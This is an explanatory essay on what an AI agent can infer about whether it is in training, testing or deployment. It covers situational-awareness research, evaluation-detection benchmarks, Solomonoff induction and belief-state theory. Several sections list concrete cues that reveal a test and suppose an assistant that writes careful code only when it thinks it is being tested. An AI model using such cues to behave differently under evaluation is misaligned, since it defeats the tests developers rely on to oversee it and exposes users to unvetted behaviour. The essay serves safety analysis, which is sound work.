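# What an Agent Can Infer About Its Deployment from the Regularities of Its Training Data

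## The question and the notions it needs

A learner whose only access to the world is a sequence of observations can still draw conclusions about whatever produces the sequence. How much it can infer is an old question in statistics and the theory of prediction. In machine learning, a practical version of the question is whether an AI system can use regularities in the data it receives to tell if its developers are training it, testing it or deploying it.

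Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, made this ability part of what they call situational awareness. By their definition, a model has situational awareness if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models of its kind, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts are about itself. They explain the last condition with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medication every day. He will not look for the pills until he realises that he may be the man in the story.

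From here on, the example is a more ordinary case. A coding assistant built on a language model receives a folder of code, a note that the date parser fails on leap days, and permission to edit files and run commands. It cannot see who sent the task. The sender may be an engineer with a release due on Friday, or a testing team's script that will score the repair and then delete the folder. The assistant has only text to go on, such as the note, the file names and the output of each command. It can look around a little by running more commands, but their output is also text.

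### Training, testing and deployment

A regime is the situation in which the observations arise, and a language model meets three of them.

In the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In later stages the model learns to imitate example answers, and then attempts tasks while the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. In testing, which the literature mostly calls evaluation, the developers hold the weights fixed, set the model tasks and record how it does. Deployment is the use of the trained system for real purposes, with real consequences. Somebody needs the repaired date parser in deployment, but nobody needs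 it in testing.

The boundaries between these regimes are not always clear. A coding task used for training and one used for testing can have the same folder and the same automatic checks, and differ only in what the developers do with the score after the assistant's last observation. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two stages may be identical, in which case no model could distinguish them. Their definition requires a model to do so only when it is possible. Some researchers divide training into stages. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of what models know about their own circumstances, includes a question whose options are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (the imitation stage) and deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) leaves training out and treats the regime as a hidden variable with two values, evaluation and deployment.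 In this model, the regime determines how probable each sequence of observations is, and the agent chooses its actions from the sequence alone.

The answer matters because developers run tests to learn about deployment, which works only if the system behaves similarly in both. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a central assumption behind benchmarks, and one that can fail if models respond to signs that they are being tested. Suppose the assistant writes careful code whenever a session looks like a test and careless code otherwise. It could pass a thousand tests and still write careless code for users. Current models can already distinguish tests from real sessions well above chance, though they may not act on the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured twelve models and found that a randomly chosen test looked more test-like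 to the model than a randomly chosen real session between 76 and 89 percent of the time.

### Prediction, process and regime

People who ask what a learner can infer from its data often conflate three questions: what comes next, what process is producing the data, and which regime the learner is in.

A generating process is whatever produces the learner's observations, described as a probability distribution over sequences. For a fair coin, that distribution gives each sequence of three flips a probability of one in eight. A learner that predicts the sequence very well has not necessarily found the process behind it, although Kepler's predictions of the planets were followed by Newton's mechanics.

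Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested that hope on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions. Its predictions on new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained the same network further to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have done this well, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted these predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity from each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that had access to the true masses,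 positions and velocities.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. When they had a network reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal next moves as the true one. The network had recovered enough of the position to predict which moves could come next, which was all its training had rewarded.

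A predictor can still find the process in some cases. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) returned to simulated orbits and found that the outcome depends on how many past positions the network can use. A network given a long stretch of past positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while one given only the last two arrived at a Newtonian model. This makes sense because two successive positions are enough to fix a planet's velocity. So a predictor that succeeds may or may not have found the process, and details of its design can determine which.

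The regime question is also separate. When the coding assistant runs the project's own checks, the error report names the same faulty line whether an engineer or a testing script is waiting for the repair, so predicting the report exactly does not help the assistant work out which one is waiting. Conversely, an assistant with no idea why leap days break the parser might still guess the regime correctly by noticing that the folder is named after a well-known benchmark.

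Knowing the process does not settle the regime either. A testing team can build a test from a real folder with a real bug and a message that a real engineer once wrote. Deployment also includes many processes, some of which involve no person, so the presence of a human is a poor indicator of whether a session is deployment. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they assembled questions to ask models about transcripts. They dropped one question from an earlier set because it assumed that a human user is behind every real session and so mislabeled automated traffic, such as an email-sorting pipeline.

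Some parts of a single session can also suggest real use while others suggest a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which reports tests of models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, separates the realism of the task from the realism of the environment, which consists of the user's messages and the output of the model's tools. For example, a model might be given a believable bug to fix in a folder where every command returns suspiciously tidy output.

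### Weighing two hypotheses

The remaining notions all concern a learner with two hypotheses and some evidence. For example, a drawer holds ten coins. Nine are fair, and one lands heads 80 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin and starts flipping it.

The prior is the probability that the learner gives a hypothesis before the evidence comes in: here, one in ten for the biased coin. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A head has probability 0.8 from the biased coin and 0.5 from a fair one, so each head carries a ratio of 1.6 in favour of bias, and each tail a ratio of 0.4. The posterior is the probability after the evidence, and Bayes' theorem links the three:

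posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

After five heads in a row, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 to the fifth power, or about 10.5. Multiplying this by the prior odds of one to nine gives posterior odds of about 1.17 to one, so the learner should put the chance that it is watching the biased coin at 54 percent.

Suppose the coding assistant sees a certain folder name in 30 percent of tests and 1 percent of real sessions (the numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 30 in favour of a test. If only one session in a thousand is a test, the posterior probability of a test is still about 3 percent.

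KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log likelihood ratio gained per observation when one of the two hypotheses is true. In symbols, for a true distribution P and a rival Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. If the biased coin is in play, each flip yields on average 0.28 bits of evidence against the fair one. If a fair coin is in play, each flip yields 0.32 bits against the biased one. The two numbers differ because the average runs over different data, and the gap can be extreme. A single tail refutes the hypothesis that a coin has two heads, while no run of heads, however long, quite refutes the hypothesis that it is fair. A folder name that occurs only in tests works like the tail: its presence settles the matter, and its absence may mean very little.

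Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. For one flip of the two coins it is 0.3, the difference in the probability of heads. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the best possible guesser picks the true one with probability one half plus half the distance, which is 65 percent for a single flip. If an assistant acts only on what it has seen, its probability of taking any given action can differ between tests and deployment by at most the distance between the distributions of sequences it sees in each.

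These notions make it possible to say exactly when predicting well requires a view about the regime. An ideal predictor that is unsure of the regime averages over both possibilities:

P(next) = P(test) × P(next, if a test) + P(deployment) × P(next, if deployment),

with every probability taken in the light of the history so far. For the error report the two conditional probabilities are equal, so the weights in front of them drop out, and an assistant 99 percent sure of a test makes the same prediction as one that is 1 percent sure. The user's next message is another matter. An engineer may well change the requirements halfway through, and a testing script usually will not. There the weights make a difference, and a learner that has them right will predict better. Training on prediction therefore encourages a learner to track the regime only where the regimes differ in what comes next.

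### Evidence in the context and evidence in the weights

A language model can draw information from its context and its weights. The context is the text of the current session, which includes the instructions, the conversation, and the output of its tools. The weights hold what the model learned during training.

The cues in a coding session are in the context. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report by researchers on the MATS programme in early 2025, looked for features of a session associated with models judging it to be real. Coding sessions looked more authentic to the models when requirements changed midway and there was a lot of back-and-forth, and less authentic when they contained simplified tools or placeholder paths such as "/testbed/" or "foo/bar.py". In chat, typing errors suggested a real user and multiple-choice options suggested a test. These findings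 describe what swayed the models, and they come from a small collection in which the researchers had to generate much of the "real" coding data themselves. For example, formal system instructions made coding sessions seem real but made chats seem artificial, and the researchers suspected that the coding result merely reflected how they had made their data.

These cues are informative only in combination with background knowledge. When "/testbed/" appears in the context, the assistant can assign it a likelihood ratio only if it has some idea how often such paths occur in tests and how often in working engineers' folders. It can get that idea, which is stored in its weights, only from its training, where it may have read the code of public benchmarks and papers about them.

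Berglund and colleagues called the use of such absorbed facts out-of-context reasoning, and tested it on a small scale. They trained language models on statements about fictitious chatbots, including that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so a model could reply in German only by recalling and combining facts from two separate documents. A model that recognises a safety test from a paper in its training data would be doing the same kind of reasoning with higher stakes.

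The two sources can compete. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) treats a model as having two predictors, one that uses the context and one that uses the weights, and a gate that learns when to use each. The model relies on its weights where training data are plentiful, and on the context where data are scarce but the context is useful. The study also found that making real language models memorise more could override their use of the context. If that holds for judgements about the regime, an assistant trained on many test-like sessions might treat a new session as a test regardless of what the folder in front of it contains.

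*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both sources, context and weights, by the bits they save a model on new queries. One bit saved means the model gave the correct outcome twice the probability it otherwise would have. Some of that saving may not come from evidence about the query, since almost any context can correct a model's poor starting assumptions about what kind of output to expect.

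The prior is harder to estimate than the likelihoods. Training documents can show what tests look like, but they cannot show what share of this particular model's sessions will be tests, because its developers and customers mostly decide that later. With the invented figures above, an assistant that sees the telltale folder name puts the probability of a test at 3 percent if its prior was one in a thousand, and at 97 percent if its prior was one in two.

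## What ideal sequence prediction guarantees

The learner with the drawer of coins knew which hypotheses to consider and how common each was. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for a learner that starts without this knowledge. It covers every process that a computer program could describe. No machine can use this prior exactly, but it serves as a standard for how much a learner could infer from data alone.

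### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff's construction uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Imagine writing its program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Most such programs do nothing useful, but some print sequences of bits. The universal prior M gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

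where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. A given program of 10 bits comes up with probability one in 1,024, and a given program of 20 bits with probability about one in a million, so short programs count for most. To predict the next bit, the learner divides the probability of the longer sequence by the probability of the sequence so far.

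*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents this as a way of combining two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. The sum includes every program that fits the observations, but each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

The programs in the sum involve no chance, but the prior covers chance processes too. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, sets out an equivalent form in which M is a weighted sum over processes:

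M(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Here ν(x) is the probability of x under the process ν, K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities, and ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. A fair coin has a very small K. The coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time has a slightly larger K, because its program has to contain the number 0.8.

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. So if μ is the process that really produces the data, then for every sequence x, and again up to a constant factor,

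M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is called dominance. It implies the main guarantee, which is that a specialist's total lead over M, measured in bits of log probability, can never exceed the specialist's own complexity. A specialist can still predict some sequences better than M does. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that only prints zeros. It predicts an all-zeros sequence perfectly, while M always assigns a little probability to a one.

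### The error bound

Taking logarithms of both sides of the dominance inequality shows that the log likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution μ over M is at most K(μ) bits on any sequence of any length. The average of this log ratio under μ is the KL divergence over the whole sequence, so the divergence is also at most K(μ) bits.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the KL divergence of the sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. This sum therefore never exceeds K(μ) bits, however many steps the learner predicts.

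The last part of the argument turns divergence into prediction error. For a single binary observation, the squared difference between two predicted probabilities is at most ½ ln 2 times the divergence in bits, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. (For the two coins, the squared difference is 0.09 and the limit is about 0.096.) Adding up the steps gives Solomonoff's result:

Σ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant,

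where E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce.

Suppose the shortest program for the true process is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text. If we ignore the constant, the total expected squared error is at most 347. Each step on which the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most about 35,000, however long the sequence is.

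When the process is deterministic, a stronger result holds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a learner that always guesses the bit it finds more probable. When it guesses wrong, it has given the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence at least halves. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^(−1,000), so the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

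These guarantees are strong for a learner that began with no knowledge of the process, but they weaken as K grows. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for the text people write. If it were a billion bits, the same calculation would allow 35 billion bad steps.

The bound also does not restrict when the errors occur. Hutter writes, "Nothing can be said for which t these deviations occur." A learner may predict well for a very long time and then make a large share of its errors in one burst. A process that changes its rules halfway has a longer program than one that does not, so its bound is larger and allows for the errors that follow the change.

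### Merging of opinions

The error bound concerns the next observation, but a learner may also want to predict the whole future, including whether the rules will ever change. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers such predictions. It assumes absolute continuity, which means that the learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. Under this assumption, with probability one, the total variation distance between the learner's predictions about the whole future and the true ones shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

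The theorem's distance covers every event in the infinite future, including events that no finite amount of data can establish, such as every future raven being black. Researchers call convergence in this distance strong merging. The universal prior meets the theorem's assumption because it dominates every computable process, and Leike concludes that it merges strongly with all of them. If the true process produces only black ravens, the learner's probability that all ravens are black approaches one.

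Weak merging, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in the 1990s, guarantees accuracy only about the next observation, or about any fixed number of observations ahead. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads so far, meets only this weaker standard. With the 80 percent coin, its estimate for the next flip gets arbitrarily close to the right probability. But the rule is equivalent to spreading belief evenly over every possible bias, so it gives probability zero to the true claim that the share of heads will settle at exactly 80 percent, and no number of flips will change that.

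A coding assistant that had merged only weakly with the source of its sessions could predict the next error report very well and still be wrong about whether the sessions will one day come from engineers instead of scripts. Strong merging would correct that prediction too, but only in the limit, and the theorem does not specify how long this takes.

Philosophers have used merging to answer the complaint that Bayesian conclusions depend on arbitrary priors, since people who start with different priors end up agreeing. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) defend that use but point out that the condition for merging is substantive, because the forecasters must already share some basic assumptions about the process they are watching. Solomonoff proposed making the shared assumption as weak as possible by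 assuming only that some program describes the process.

### What the guarantees assume

That assumption can fail, because most real numbers are not computable and a coin could therefore have a bias that no program can calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that every physical system we know of is computable, and that the exceptions matter little anyway. Every incomputable bias has computable biases arbitrarily close to it. More generally, if some computable predictor does well on a process, M does nearly as well, falling behind by at most the length of that predictor's program. Strong merging fails for the incomputable coin, but predictions of the next flip remain good on all but a share of steps that shrinks to zero.

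A more serious exception is a world that contains the predictor. Imagine a process that calculates which bit M assigns the higher probability and then produces the other one. M's predictions would be wrong at every step. This does not contradict the theorem, because no program can calculate M's predictions, so the process is not computable. But it does mean that M's hypotheses leave out worlds with other reasoners like M. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the same problem for AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that predicts with the universal prior and plans accordingly. AIXI is incomputable, so its hypotheses cannot include an environment that contains itself or another AIXI. The proposed repair is a larger class of hypotheses. Leike constructed one in which agents can learn to predict each other, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework for agents that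 are part of the world they predict. The gap can therefore be closed in theory, but only with reasoners that, like AIXI, cannot be built.

The choice of universal machine matters as well, because program length depends on the programming language. A process that takes 1,000 bits in one language may take 5,000 in another. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translating program, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of the translator, whatever the process. The priors of two machines also dominate each other, so by Blackwell and Dubins they merge. But as Leike notes, the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, concludes that a prior expresses inductive assumptions, which nobody can justify absolutely, and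 that in this sense there is no universal prior. The reply about merging helps only where data that bear on the disagreement keep arriving.

Another problem is that nobody can run the predictor. An algorithm can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but there is no way to compute how close it has got. A different prior would not help, because Hutter shows that no prior computable to any desired accuracy can dominate every computable process. The reason is that if a predictor is computable, so is the process that always does the opposite of what it predicts. Every computable predictor therefore fails completely on some computable sequence.

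Rathmanner and Hutter answer that an ideal can be useful without being attainable. Searching a chess game to its end would give perfect play. No computer can do this, but programs that search part of the way beat world champions. M also has workable approximations, such as the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Leike reports that, for any process whose probabilities a program can estimate reasonably fast, the speed prior predicts the next observation well on all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes language models as approximations of this kind too.

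But the chess analogy is too optimistic, at least for rare processes, because an approximation need not inherit the guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyzes how badly a predictor can do on one particular process when its overall KL divergence from the universal prior is small. The worst-case error grows in proportion to 2^K, where K is the complexity of the process, while Solomonoff's bound grows only in proportion to K. A process of complexity K contributes about 2^(−K) to the average, so a predictor can do badly on it and still do very well on average.

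The learner discussed so far only watches. An agent that acts also influences what it sees, and it learns only from what its own actions lead it to observe. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent comes to estimate correctly how well its current way of acting will work, if its prior includes the true environment. The proof does not extend to actions the agent never takes. Suppose the coding assistant wrongly believes that reading a project's edit history is a waste of time. It will predict quite accurately what happens when it skips the history, but it will never find out that the edit histories in tests all begin on the same day.

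The obvious remedy is to explore. With Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. Leike shows that such an agent eventually does as well as possible from the situation it is then in. But exploration may already have led it into a trap it can't escape. An assistant that deleted a company's only copy of its customer records to see what would happen could not restore them.

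### A change of rules at step T

In the most favorable case, the process is computable, the machine is a natural one, and the learner can somehow calculate M. After observing a long sequence that obeys certain rules, the learner considers two hypotheses. One is that these rules hold forever, and the other is that they hold until step T and different rules apply from then on.

The program for the second hypothesis must contain everything in the first program, plus the date and the new rules. Suppose this adds 20 bits. That is a small addition, since specifying an arbitrary step among the first million would take about 20 bits by itself. The prior odds of the second hypothesis against the first are then 2^(−20), or 1 to 1,048,576.

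Up to step T the two hypotheses give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio at each step is exactly 1, and 1 multiplied by itself a billion times is still 1:

posterior odds = 2^(−20) × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 2^(−20).

The odds of a change at T are about one in a million after ten steps, and they are still about one in a million after ten billion steps if T has not yet arrived. More training of the same kind gives the learner no evidence about whether the change will happen.

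This is consistent with strong merging, under which a learner in a world of permanent rules becomes sure that they are permanent. When step T passes and nothing changes, the learner can rule out a change at T. Hypotheses with later dates keep their relative odds, but less and less prior weight remains among them, so the learner grows more confident in permanence. A training run can therefore refute only the changes that would have happened during training. If deployment starts right after the last training step, the change that matters most is the earliest one that training could not have refuted.

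The remaining weight is spread unevenly. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones in a row, M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to a zero, where K(n) is the number of bits needed to describe n. A million is easier to describe than 982,093, so M assigns a higher probability to a break in the pattern after exactly a million ones than after 982,093. They defend this as reasonable caution, since simple numbers turn up more often in the world. Similarly, a change on a round date takes fewer bits to describe than one on an arbitrary date. Total doubt about the future still shrinks to zero, but Leike notes that it does so more slowly than any computable function.

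If the change does come, an ideal learner recovers quickly. Suppose the old rules gave each bit a probability of one half and the new ones fix every bit. Each observation after T then doubles the odds of a change, and after 20 observations they are even. For other changes, the argument behind the error bound can be restarted at T with an allowance of 20 bits. The expected total of squared errors from then on is at most about 7, which allows roughly 700 steps with an error of 0.1 or more. (Other methods can detect a change after it has happened without a universal prior.) A few hundred poor forecasts are a nuisance for a weather forecaster, but an assistant that has just received access to a bank's payment system could make all of its errors on the first afternoon and do serious harm.

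The example also shows which of the earlier replies hold up. Merging was supposed to make the choice of machine unimportant in the long run, but before T the data cannot correct it. One could design a universal machine on which "until T, then otherwise" is a basic instruction and "for ever" takes extra bits to write. A learner using that machine would expect the change, and the same billion observations would leave it just as confident as they left its rival. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of point in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. Preferring "green" is a sensible assumption, but the emeralds did not supply it. (A stranger worry, which a later section takes up, is that simulators inside some of the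 short programs might try to influence the universal prior on purpose.)

Approximation is an even bigger problem here. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million contributes about a millionth of a predictor's average loss. A trained network could therefore treat the change as impossible, or be very wrong about what follows it, with almost no effect on its training score. The one-in-a-million figure applies to the ideal learner, but a real model trained only on data from before T might assign the change almost any probability, and we could not work out which from its training score.

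### When the training data do help

The odds stayed fixed because both hypotheses predicted the same data before T. In other cases, training data can provide evidence about a change that has not happened yet, in at least two ways.

The training data may describe the change from training to deployment, since a language model's training text includes release notes, engineering blogs and papers about how companies train, test and deploy models. Such documents are likely if companies really do these things. If training never ended, the fact that so many people wrote about deployment would need another explanation. The documents also shorten the description of a change, because a program that must reproduce them anyway can reuse their account of deployment instead of specifying the new rules from scratch. If that reduces the extra length from 20 bits to, say, 3, the odds of a change rise from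 about one in a million to one in eight.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound that captures this effect. After n observations, the total error still to come is at most

(K(μ | past) + K(n)) ln 2 + a constant,

where K(μ | past) is the length of the shortest program for the true process when the program can consult everything observed so far. (They measure error slightly differently here, with a quantity called the Hellinger distance.) They illustrate it with a complex image of about a million bits that repeats for ever. Before the first showing, the bound on future error is in the region of a million. After one showing it is tiny, because the rest of the program is just "repeat that". If the future has nothing to do with the past, K(μ | past) is nearly as large as K(μ) was at the start, and the learner has gained almost nothing. The bound does not assume that the future will resemble the past.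 It charges the learner for every respect in which it does not.

The data may also contain earlier changes of the same kind. Suppose the rules changed at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. A program that changes them every thousand steps is now a strong candidate, and a program that stops after the third change needs extra bits to specify the stop. At step 3,500 the learner should expect another change at 4,000, even though it has seen no observations from the next set of rules. A language model's training is somewhat like this, since it moves from ordinary text to example answers and then to scored tasks. After several such changes, a program needs few extra bits to add one more stage, but the learner can't tell from the earlier changes whether that stage will be deployment or more training.

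## Which hidden structure a sequence can reveal

The two hypotheses about step T gave different predictions once T had passed, so the data could eventually distinguish them. Some hypotheses give the same predictions at every step. Suppose a man has a fair coin in each pocket, chooses which to flip by a private rule, and calls out only the results. Whatever his rule is, every sequence of n results has probability 2^(−n), so no number of results would tell a listener which pocket the last coin came from, or even that there are two coins.

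### Processes that no data can separate

Two processes are observationally equivalent if they give every observation sequence the same probability. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) states this definition for hidden Markov models, which emit a symbol and move to their next hidden state at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If the man picks each pocket at random, we can model him with two hidden states, but he is equivalent to a man with one coin, who needs only one. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) notes more generally that one can build a model with more states that produces the same observations.

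No amount of data can help a learner distinguish two equivalent processes. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every sequence, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds for every learner, including one that uses the universal prior. A learner can be confident about which of the two it faces only if it was already confident before seeing any data.

Suppose a testing team keeps the logs of real sessions with the coding assistant. The team picks a log at random and shows the assistant everything up to the last point where it had to choose a command. The team records the command the assistant chooses and then deletes the session, whereas in deployment the same command would have run on a company's files. Everything the assistant sees before choosing is equally probable in testing and in deployment, so none of it is evidence for either. The two differ in what the command does after the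 assistant has chosen it.

How closely replayed sessions match real ones depends on how the team picks its logs. If one real session in 10,000 offers an opportunity to delete customer records, and half of the replayed sessions do, then such an opportunity favours a test by a likelihood ratio of 5,000, even though every log is genuine.

Where the replay stops also matters, because a log contains replies only to the commands that the assistant gave in the original session. The definition therefore has to be stricter for an agent that acts. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) counts two models as equivalent only if they agree about the observations for every sequence of actions. A recording that runs past the first free choice will usually fail this condition, because the assistant can do something that nobody did in the original session.

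Processes that are not equivalent can still be impossible to tell apart in practice. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) shows that this depends on whether the observer gets one sequence or many. Suppose that 60 percent of tests and 40 percent of real sessions open with a greeting, and that everything after the opening line is the same. A greeting gives the assistant a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a test, and the rest of the session adds no evidence, however long it runs. Developers who keep transcripts of a thousand sessions from the same source could identify that source easily, but an assistant that starts each session with an empty context has only one session to go on.

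### What a predictor can recover

Even when the data cannot identify their generator, they may still identify the causal states of the process, a concept from computational mechanics, which grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems. Each causal state groups together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the whole future. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. They also prove that any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well must draw at least as many distinctions and use more memory.

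The Zero-One-Random process shows how much of the past a causal state can leave out. It repeatedly emits a 0, a 1, and then a random bit. A thousand steps contain more than 300 random bits, so there are more than 2^300 possible pasts, but the old random bits don't affect what comes next. Once an observer knows where the process is in its cycle, every past belongs to one of three causal states, depending on which position comes next.

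The data determine a process's causal states, but many different generators fit the same data. Zero-One-Random sequences could come from a short program, a clerk with a coin, or a machine with separate but identical circuits for weekdays and weekends. Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, call such generators rival presentations of a process, and note that some are larger than the set of causal states and some are smaller. A generator can be smaller because it needs only its own current state to produce the next symbol, whereas an observer has to work that state out from the symbols.

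Shalizi and Crutchfield also use "causal" in a weak sense, roughly David Hume's, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the observer sees the whole system. If part of the system is hidden, as a testing team is from the assistant, the observer can rely on the causal states only for prediction.

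A predictor that keeps only the causal state may discard evidence about its regime. Suppose the first line of a session names a folder that makes a test 97 percent likely, and that tests and real sessions look exactly alike from then on. A past with that folder name and a past with an ordinary one imply the same future, so they belong to the same causal state. An ideal predictor with the least possible memory would discard the name. It would need to keep the name if an engineer, unlike a script, might change the requirements an hour later. This extends the earlier point about the next observation, since tracking the regime helps prediction when the difference will show up at any later time, even if it doesn't affect the next word.

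### Updating beliefs about hidden states

An observer who knows exactly how a generator works still has to infer its current state. The belief state is the list of probabilities that the observer gives to the hidden states after what it has seen. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after a new symbol x as

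η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1).

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. The 1 is a column of ones that adds up the entries of the numerator, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula is Bayes' theorem with an added step for movement between states. If the only hidden states were "test" and "deployment", and a session never switched between them, it would reduce to the rule for the two coins. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) gives the same formula for an agent that acts, with a separate table for each pair of action and observation.

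In Zero-One-Random, an observer who has seen nothing gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The position that always emits 0 could not have produced it. The position that always emits 1 contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the random bit would come next. The random position contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the cycle would start again. The observer divides each contribution by their sum, 1/2, and gets a probability of 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that the cycle starts again.

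If the second symbol is also a 1, the observer knows the process was not at the start, where it would have emitted a 0. The second 1 was therefore the random bit, and the next symbol must be a 0. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Seen so far | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
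| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The observer makes the same forecast for the next symbol after 10 as after 01, but its beliefs are different. If the next symbol is a 0, the one after it must be a 1 in the first case and a 0 in the second. An observer that remembered only its latest forecast could not tell these cases apart.

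Three symbols are always enough for an observer to find its place in Zero-One-Random, but other processes can take longer. In the Even Process, 1s come in runs of even length with at least one 0 between them, so an observer who has seen only 1s does not know whether the current run is at an odd or an even count until the first 0 appears. Crutchfield and colleagues report that, for processes with finitely many causal states, the average uncertainty about the causal state shrinks exponentially as the observer sees more symbols.

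### Belief states inside transformers

All of this describes an ideal observer. Shai and colleagues were the first to look for belief states inside transformers, which learn only by predicting the next token. They generated sequences from small hidden Markov models, so they could calculate the correct belief at every point, and compared those beliefs with the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token.

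Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The correct beliefs in Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of 64 activations that best matched the three probabilities. The resulting pattern closely resembled the fractal and became sharper during training.

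With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might be able to produce a fractal from any data. To check this, the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences. The targets still formed the same pattern, but the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on 20 percent of the unshuffled data, and it worked about as well on the other 80 percent. The activations therefore contained information about the correct belief for each sequence.

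In Mess3, the forecast and the belief carry the same information, so the process could not be used to test whether the network represented more than its next forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, Random-Random-XOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The researchers measured how far apart each pair of belief states lay in the network's activations. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for these measurements with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit forecasts. The researchers found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all the network's layers, because the final layer, which produces the forecast, had lost some of the distinctions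 between belief states.

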